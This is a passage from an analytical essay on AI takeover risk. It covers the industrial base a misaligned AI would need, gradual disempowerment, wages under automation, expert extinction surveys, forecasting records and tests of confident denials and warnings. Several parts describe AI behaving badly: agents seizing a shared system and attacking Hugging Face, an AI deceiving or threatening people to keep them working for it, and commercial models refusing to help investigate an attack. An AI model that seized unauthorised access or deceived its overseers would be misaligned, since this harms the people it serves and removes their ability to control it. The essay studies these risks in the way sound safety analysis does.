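Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a capable AI is not automatically a powerful one. But an AI can take access that nobody meant to give it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

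### Doing without people

An AI that got rid of people too soon would destroy itself. It would need power stations, fuel and a working grid, along with cooling and spare parts for its computers. To replace those computers, it would need chip factories, which depend on very pure chemicals and on machines that only a few companies can make. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. Robots could do this work, but they need motors, batteries and sensors, and other robots would have to mine the metals and repair the machines.

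Some of these needs are more urgent than others. A gas power station without fuel stops almost at once, while solar panels can work for decades. Chips fall in between. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work roughly 200 times in 54 days. At that rate, 8% of the chips would have a fault each year. If every fault were permanent and nobody replaced the chips, half of them would be gone after about eight years. An AI with solar power could therefore run for some time without new chips, but would eventually need to make them.

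How long it would take to replace human workers depends on how fast robots could build more robots. Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimated in 2025 that robot factories using roughly today's technology could copy themselves about once a year if AI did all the thinking. The world has nearly five million industrial robots. Reaching a billion would take about 7.6 doublings, which is nearly eight years at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one every four months. *AI 2027* is closer to the faster rate, since its scenario takes between two and three years to get from the first superintelligence to a world that no longer needs people.

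Both calculations could be far off. Most industrial robots are arms bolted to a factory floor that repeat a few movements, so the AI would start with far fewer than five million useful workers. But it would not have to replace the whole human economy. If 20 million robots could maintain a small supply of chips and electricity, two doublings would be enough. There seems to be no careful published estimate of the smallest industrial base that could sustain an advanced AI.

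An AI's dependence on human labour would do more to keep people alive than to keep them in control. An AI could pay for electricity like any other customer, and the power station's workers wouldn't need to know what it was for. It could also deceive or threaten people whose help it needed. An AI that made the most important decisions while people kept its machines running would already have outcompeted human civilisation. People could still try to stop working for it, but they would have to recognise the danger and act together before robots could replace them.

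### Losing control without a fight

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI planned a takeover. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. These needs give ordinary people some influence and help keep institutions roughly in line with human interests. If AI could fill the same roles more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to serve people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to governments funded by oil revenue, which are often less responsive to citizens because they don't rely on taxing them.

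Losses in one area could lead to losses in another. A company with few human employees could use its profits to lobby for laws that favour companies like itself. AI could also produce most of the news and entertainment that shape how people see the change. Each step might look sensible to the people taking it, because a firm that kept human managers would lose business to faster rivals.

One objection is that people would own the AI, could ask it to protect their interests, and would have years to notice what was happening. Workers still receive about half of the world's income, and this share would probably fall a long way before they lost most of their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can delegate decisions without permanently losing control, since they may keep the right and the practical means to take the decisions back. But they might never use that right if each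 country feared that doing so would make it fall behind.

The argument is convincing that these pressures exist, but their strength is unclear. Unlike in the paperclip story, every AI might do exactly what its owner asked. A misaligned AI could still benefit from the process, since it could gain money and authority legally and would have less need to hide.

### Gains from trade and a living wage

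Economists sometimes answer fears of displacement with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at every task, both can gain if people specialise in the tasks where they are least far behind. The principle is correct, but it doesn't determine how much people will earn.

Suppose that in an hour a robot can write 1,000 reports or clean 100 rooms, while a person can write one report or clean one room. The robot could write ten reports in the time it takes to clean a room, while the person could write only one. The person should therefore clean, and can earn up to what it would cost to have a robot do the same work.

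| | Robots are scarce | Robots are plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an hour of robot time | $10,000 | $5 |
| Price of a report | $10 | 0.5 cents |
| Price of a cleaned room | $100 | 5 cents |
| Most a person can earn in an hour | $100 | 5 cents |

In both cases the person earns ten times as much by cleaning as by writing, so the comparative advantage is the same. But with plentiful robots, the person earns 50 cents for a ten-hour day, which is below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. The person still gains from trade but may be unable to buy enough food.

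The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that wages could stay high because computing power would be scarce and its owners would reserve it for the most valuable work. This matches the first column. The following year, Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued that wages could instead fall below what people need to live if AI workers became cheap to produce. Smith's case is stronger while chips and robots remain hard to make. If factories could copy themselves every year, the second column would become more likely.

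Cheap robots would also make many goods cheaper, so 50 cents might buy more than it does now. But growing food takes land, and robots can't make much more land. If fields were worth more for solar panels than for farming, food prices could rise while wages fell.

People who owned the land or the robots could become very rich even if nobody would pay for their labour, and governments could tax that wealth to support everyone else. The danger is greatest if a misaligned AI controls the property. Ownership protects people only while courts and police enforce it, and in the world Christiano describes, AI would do much of the policing.

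## Expert opinion, and whether confident denials rest on preference or analysis

Nobody knows enough to calculate the probability of an AI takeover, but many experts have estimated it. Their estimates range from almost 0% to almost 100%, although they can read the same evidence. Some of the difference comes from the wording of the questions, and some from different expectations about how AI will develop. Hope and fear may also influence the estimates.

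### What researchers and forecasters say

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed conference attendees, members of a Greek AI association and the most-cited authors in the field. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that the median respondent gave even odds that machines would be able to do most human jobs by some date between 2040 and 2050. Respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result for humanity at about one in three.

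The largest surveys come from the research group AI Impacts. Katja Grace has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues. Different groups of respondents answered differently worded questions about extinction.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters spent several months making predictions, trying to persuade each other and revising their estimates. Superforecasters have usually proved their skill on questions about the next year or two.

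| Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Will AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Will human inability to control advanced AI cause that outcome? | 10% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | Will AI advances cause that outcome within 100 years? | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 3% |
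| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Will AI kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100? | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2.13% |

The 10% median in the second row is odd, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be a more likely cause than AI in general. Different researchers answered the two questions, but random groups of this size should hold similar opinions. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine. People also tend to give round numbers, which exaggerates the jump from 5% to 10%. The means differ less, at 16.2% and 19.4%. They are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates.

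A low estimate in these surveys is not the same as a "no" to the question of whether a misaligned AI could outcompete civilisation. The probability of a takeover by misaligned AI is roughly

$$P(\text{powerful AI}) \times P(\text{misaligned, if powerful}) \times P(\text{wins, if misaligned})$$

One researcher might put these at 50%, 10% and 100%, and another at 50%, 50% and 20%. Both would answer 5%, but the first is certain that a powerful misaligned AI would win and the second thinks it would probably lose. None of these surveys separates the three factors, so they contain little direct evidence about whether such an AI would win.

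Survey results also depend on who answers. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of self-selection. People who had come to hear about the subject at Harvard answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, and their average estimate before the event was 50.5%. They also answered more than two years after the researchers, and AI had progressed a lot in that time.

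Researchers may have become more worried. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives figures from a December 2024 survey, probably the fourth by AI Impacts. A quarter of the researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, half put it at 10% or less, and a quarter put it above 25%. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. But the people in the middle of that range agree that the risk is too large to ignore, since few industries would accept even a 1% chance of killing everyone.

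The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Readers can easily misunderstand figures from such surveys, as the panel's early results show. The institute first reported a 23% probability of a "rapid progress" scenario. A correction in its *Introducing LEAP* explains that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that this scenario most closely matched AI progress. The two can be very different, because an expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario could think it very unlikely that a majority would.

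In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI would kill at least a tenth of the world's population. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, Bloomberg called the institute's surveys the best attempt it knew of to forecast AI's effects, and concluded that AI would probably not kill everyone but that the odds were worryingly high. The institute's experts also considered losses of freedom, which need not involve any deaths. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that they put the chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 at about 25% if AI progress is rapid.

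The estimates that reach the public tend to come from individuals. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade above 10%. A summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed the period to "this decade", and Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) changed it to "by 2030". If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030.

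Shendruk objects that such percentages have no data behind them and sound more scientific than they are. Geoffrey Hinton partly agrees. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Such a figure shows that someone takes the danger seriously, but the difference between 10% and 15% means little.

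*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone could favour this policy while thinking a takeover quite unlikely.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

We can't yet check anyone's forecast of a takeover, so we look instead at how well similar experts have predicted AI's abilities. The pioneers were far too optimistic. In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty.

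In recent years, forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated AI performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that a year later the best AI would score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. It scored about 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute found the same tendency in 2025, when it assessed the short-term predictions from its tournament.

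| What AI had achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

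If the four outcomes were independent, the experts would have given this combination about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes were not independent, since one unexpected improvement in reasoning could explain several of them, so the experts' real advantage was smaller. But the superforecasters clearly knew less about where AI was heading, which weakens their 0.38% estimate for extinction. This doesn't show that the experts' 3% estimate was right, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's short-term questions, including those on other subjects.

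Forecasts have often predicted the use of AI in the physical world too early. Around 2017 the AI researcher Stuart Russell told Nathan Meikle, then a doctoral student in business, that self-driving cars would probably not drive 90% of the miles in the United States until 2025 or 2030. Russell called himself more pessimistic than most experts. A hundred members of the public gave a median answer of 2055, which Meikle (2018), in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, took as a sign that they underestimated AI. In 2026 self-driving cars still account for a tiny share of those miles, so the public's answer looks more accurate than Russell's.

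AI has become good at mathematics and programming sooner than most forecasters expected, which gives people less time to prepare for a takeover. But a takeover would also need factories, vehicles and power stations, where change has been slower than experts expected, and this could delay it.

### Hope and money

Alan Turing thought some people denied that machines could think because they didn't want it to be true. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he called this the "heads in the sand" objection. It holds that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope and believe they are impossible. People seldom put it so openly, he noted. He expected it to appeal most to intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others do and are more likely to believe it makes humans superior. He thought it was more appropriate to console such people than to refute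 them.

Scepticism can also serve someone's interests. From the 1950s, tobacco companies publicised doubts about the link between smoking and cancer in order to delay regulation. AI companies could do the same with doubts about superintelligence. University researchers have had an incentive to protect their funding. After the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field in a 1973 report, British funding for AI fell sharply. Researchers who remember such cuts have a reason to play down grand predictions that might embarrass the field again.

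By 2026, however, some of the most prominent warnings came from AI companies. Insider.gr reports that in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly called for slower development, and that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff he was open to slowing down. Warnings can also benefit a company, because they imply that its products are powerful and because any resulting rules may be harder for smaller rivals to follow. We therefore can't tell from financial interest alone which way an AI company's public statements will be biased.

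### Do people reject forecasts they dislike?

Meikle set out to test two explanations for why people might underestimate AI. One is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps growing by a fixed percentage. The other is motivated reasoning, where people reach a conclusion because they want it to be true and find reasons afterwards.

Meikle later published two experiments with Bryan Bonner in *Unaware and Unaccepting*. According to the University of Kansas announcement, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, the experiments supported both explanations. People rejected unwelcome consequences of fast progress even when they had chosen the growth rate themselves. The announcement itself underestimates exponential growth. It gives the value of a penny doubled 64 times as more than $184 billion, but the correct figure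 is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

Meikle's dissertation describes a larger set of earlier studies of Americans he recruited online. In one, he asked people to guess how much a dollar would become if it grew by 50% a year for 20 years. The answer is about $3,325, and the median error was $3,285. Nearly everyone guessed too low. This is strong evidence that people are bad at imagining exponential growth, but the question had nothing to do with AI. Meikle asked another group when there would be an even chance that machines could match people at most professions, and the median answer was 2040. AI experts had said 2045 a few years earlier. So people who misjudge compound growth don't necessarily expect AI to progress slowly.

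To look for motivated reasoning, Meikle divided 802 people into two groups. He asked one group how intelligent computers were compared with humans and how fast computers were improving, then worked out what their answers implied. For example, someone who said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year would be told that, in 50 years, computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. The other group answered the same questions with chimpanzees in place of humans. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with the implication averaged 4.29 in the human group and 4.54 in the chimpanzee group. Among people who had chosen the fastest growth rates, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89.

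Because Meikle did the arithmetic for participants, an inability to imagine exponential growth can't easily explain the gap. But people who compared computers with chimpanzees may have chosen different starting points, which would have changed the claim they were judging. The gap was also small, and even those who compared computers with humans leaned slightly towards agreeing that computers would overtake humans.

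In another study, 639 people read predictions with a neutral, pleasant or unpleasant ending. One prediction was that computers would be far more capable than humans by 2080. The pleasant version added that this would allow computers to solve problems such as world hunger, and the unpleasant version added that it would allow them to govern humans. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the neutral versions, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones. This pattern could result from wishful thinking or from a reasonable belief that very capable computers might still not govern anyone, which is the question in dispute.

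The studies give reasonable evidence that dislike of an outcome makes people somewhat less willing to accept it. Exponential growth bias has the larger effect on arithmetic, but its effect on beliefs about AI is less clear. A difference of half a point on a seven-point scale is far too small to explain why one expert gives a probability near zero and another gives 99%. Meikle studied members of the public, and experts might be less prone to wishful thinking or better at defending it.

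### What the experts disagree about

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users could control, and tended to agree that future AI would have no goals of its own and that people could always switch it off. The other saw future AI as an agent that would try to preserve itself.

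The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety. Sixty-three percent of the sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Field suggests that explaining such ideas better might change minds. But people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it, so worry could lead to familiarity as well as the reverse. Only 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than their colleagues about some standard machine learning methods.

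Many of Field's sceptics were not confident deniers. Of all respondents, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find the sources of their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, reports that they spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions that might settle the matter. At the start, the median worried participant put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

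The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the distant future. The sceptics gave about a 30% chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the worried group gave about 40%. Many sceptics thus seem to have doubted that AI would become dangerous soon and expected people to have time to respond, but they were not claiming that machines could never defeat humanity.

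In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI models to analyse interviews released on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each speaker's case into premises and sorted these into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared optimists with pessimists, looking for root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

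| Kind of premise | Share of premises in arguments about existential risk | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions account for most of the remaining disagreement. The speakers mostly agreed about what AI can do now and that extinction would be bad, but they disagreed about what would happen next and why. The most common pessimistic argument was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. Optimists often replied that there is no believable route to superintelligence in the near future, or that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved.

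Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, so the models seem to have extracted the arguments fairly well. But the guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts, and a few speakers with many arguments can appear in thousands of comparisons.

People who give their reasons in public may still keep their motives to themselves. A podcast guest whose real reason for denying that AI could take over was that the prospect horrified them would instead offer a causal claim or a forecast, and the analysis would count it as one. Koçak and colleagues accept this limit and make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. Their results show that most of the stated disagreement is about questions that evidence could help to settle.

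### Testing the denials

We can't see anyone's motives directly, but we can ask whether an argument depends on them. A useful test has three parts:

1. Would the argument be just as strong for someone who hoped for the opposite conclusion?
2. Does it make a claim that evidence could contradict?
3. Has that claim held so far?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, thinks the danger is close to zero. Koçak and colleagues describe one of his arguments, that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Neither claim depends on what he would like to happen, and evidence could count against both.

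The evidence so far is mixed. About four months after OpenAI first showed a model that reasoned at length, the Chinese company DeepSeek released one too, which supports his view of how ideas spread. But some developers now withhold their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. When Hugging Face needed AI to investigate the attack in July 2026, the leading commercial models refused to help, although a freely available one worked. His argument also assumes that people's assistants are loyal and that a failed defence can be repaired in time.

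LeCun's forecasts about language models have done worse. In early 2022 he said that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, however powerful the model became. Chatbots answered such questions correctly within about a year. He has also argued that small errors must accumulate as a model writes. If each word has a 0.1% chance of being fatally wrong, only 37% of 1,000-word answers will have no fatal error. This is right if errors can't be corrected, but reasoning models often notice their mistakes and go back, and their results have generally improved when they write more before answering. LeCun has since left Meta and started a company developing a different kind of AI, so he has a professional interest in the failure of language models. He may still be right that their abilities have a ceiling. That would delay a dangerous AI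 but would not show that one built in another way would be safe.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that people who fear AI are projecting the psychology of ambitious men onto machines. He also finds it absurd that an AI could be brilliant enough to transform the world yet destroy it by misunderstanding an instruction. The first argument is sound, and people who fear AI can accept it because it is close to the orthogonality thesis. But it doesn't address instrumental convergence, which requires no desire to dominate. The second argument doesn't address Yudkowsky's concern, which is an AI that understands what people meant but has a different goal.

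Pinker also thought it unlikely that engineers clever enough to build such an AI would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. Developers do test their models extensively, but OpenAI restarted the hacking tests in July after its agents had seized control of a shared system, and the attack on Hugging Face began during those tests. Pinker's book argues that human life has been getting better, so his view of AI fits a conclusion he already held. But the argument is weak because of its premises, regardless of what he already believed.

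Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that human-level AI is impossible. According to Philosophics' *A Reflection on AI, Bias, and the Limits of Technology* (2024), they reason that human cognition is too complex for mathematical models to capture. Even an investor who wanted human-level AI would have to answer this argument, so it passes the first part of the test. They also conclude that machines will never master human conversation, which is a bold claim that evidence can contradict.

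An experiment published in 2025 by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen counts against that claim. People chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5 at the same time, then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a human character, they chose it 73% of the time. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that five minutes is too short to show mastery. But the deeper problem is that an AI need not copy the brain to outperform it, just as chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling their minds.

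Barak and Edelman's argument, that people with short-term AI could match an AI with long-term goals, does best on the test. It would be just as strong for a reader who wanted machines to win, and Barak and Edelman state the hypothesis that would have to be true for people to lose. One of their supporting claims, that reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, no longer holds. The central claim is still open because nobody has run the long contest between the two kinds of AI that would settle it. Barak joined OpenAI more than a year after writing the essay, so his job there can't be why he made the argument.

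All four cases give reasons that a reader who dislikes the conclusion would still have to answer, so none amounts to Turing's "heads in the sand". But those reasons don't support a confident "no". LeCun, and Barak and Edelman, give reasons to expect that people could defend themselves under certain conditions, which might not hold.

### Testing the warnings

Confident warnings should face the same test. According to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares says the most likely outcome is that literally everyone dies. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning evidence could prove them wrong. This is a problem for Soares because a year without a catastrophe doesn't rule out a later one, and the only decisive confirmation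 of his claim would be an event that nobody survived to record.

But parts of the case are testable. The biologist and computer scientist Eric Xing disputes the idea that an AI could simply design a deadly virus and have someone make it. He points out that each step in building one depends on the right sequence, temperature and order, and that a single mistake can ruin the whole thing. Experiments could show how much AI help reduces those difficulties. Khlaaf's standard also applies to confident denials, since "it will never happen" is hard to confirm for the same reason.

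Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99%, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his argument, safety would require extremely complex software to run without faults for a hundred years or more, no one has ever produced such software, and there would be no second chance. People who hope AI will be safe should take this argument as seriously as people who fear AI.

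However, the chance of failure can be low even when safety can't be guaranteed. If the chance of a fatal failure is 1% each year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37%, but at 0.01% each year it is about 99%. Yampolskiy's conclusion therefore depends on how often faults would be fatal, which the impossibility of perfect software doesn't settle.

People who warn about AI have predicted the speed of its progress better than its form. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave AI a chance above 16% of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Christiano gave it 8%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. But years earlier Yudkowsky had thought a small group might suddenly build a superintelligence with a few key insights. Progress has instead come from large companies that spent billions of dollars and released a long series of improving models. Neither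 result tests his claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

Selection and social pressure could bias people who warn about AI. Someone who thinks AI is harmless is unlikely to take a job preventing disaster, so a survey of safety researchers will find worried people even if the danger is small. Safety researchers also often know each other and share employers and funders. A person who has devoted a career to a danger may find it hard to conclude that it was exaggerated.

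Money could have a similar effect. Charities that warn about AI depend on donors who believe the warnings. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has long treated AI as a major danger and has paid for much of the Forecasting Research Institute's work. But the institute published the superforecasters' very low estimates, which gave the foundation's critics a strong argument. That finding deserves some extra trust because it was awkward for the foundation that helped pay for it.

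People at AI companies can also be under pressure to sound less worried than they are. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that executives made their public statements sound sensible but expressed fear in private. His resignation is good evidence that he believes the danger is real, but it can't show that he is right, since people also give up good jobs for mistaken beliefs.

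### When a motive matters

Someone's motives should affect our judgement when we are relying on their word, but not when we are relying on their argument. If a tobacco company publishes a mathematical proof, readers can check each step, and the company's profits don't affect whether the proof is valid. Rejecting an argument because of its source is called the genetic fallacy.

Readers who can't check an expert's reasons have to treat the verdict itself as evidence, and the expert's motives affect how strong that evidence is. Suppose we think a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and an expert says it is safe. If the expert would say this 80% of the time when the system is safe and 20% of the time when it is dangerous, the probability that it is safe rises from 50% to 80%. If the expert would say it 95% of the time either way, the probability stays at 50%, though the expert could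 still be right.

Motives can also affect which arguments reach us. If a company asks ten researchers to look for flaws and publishes only the most reassuring report, that report may mislead readers even if every line is accurate. Readers can correct for this by looking for the other nine reports or by asking people with different interests to search for flaws. Even someone who distrusts LeCun or Yudkowsky therefore has a practical reason to read both.

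A willingness to change one's mind is another sign that a view rests partly on evidence. In 2023 Christiano thought that people would probably be all right if every AI system of the kind then in use turned on them at once. By September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). AI systems had changed a great deal in between, so an estimate based on their capabilities should have changed too.
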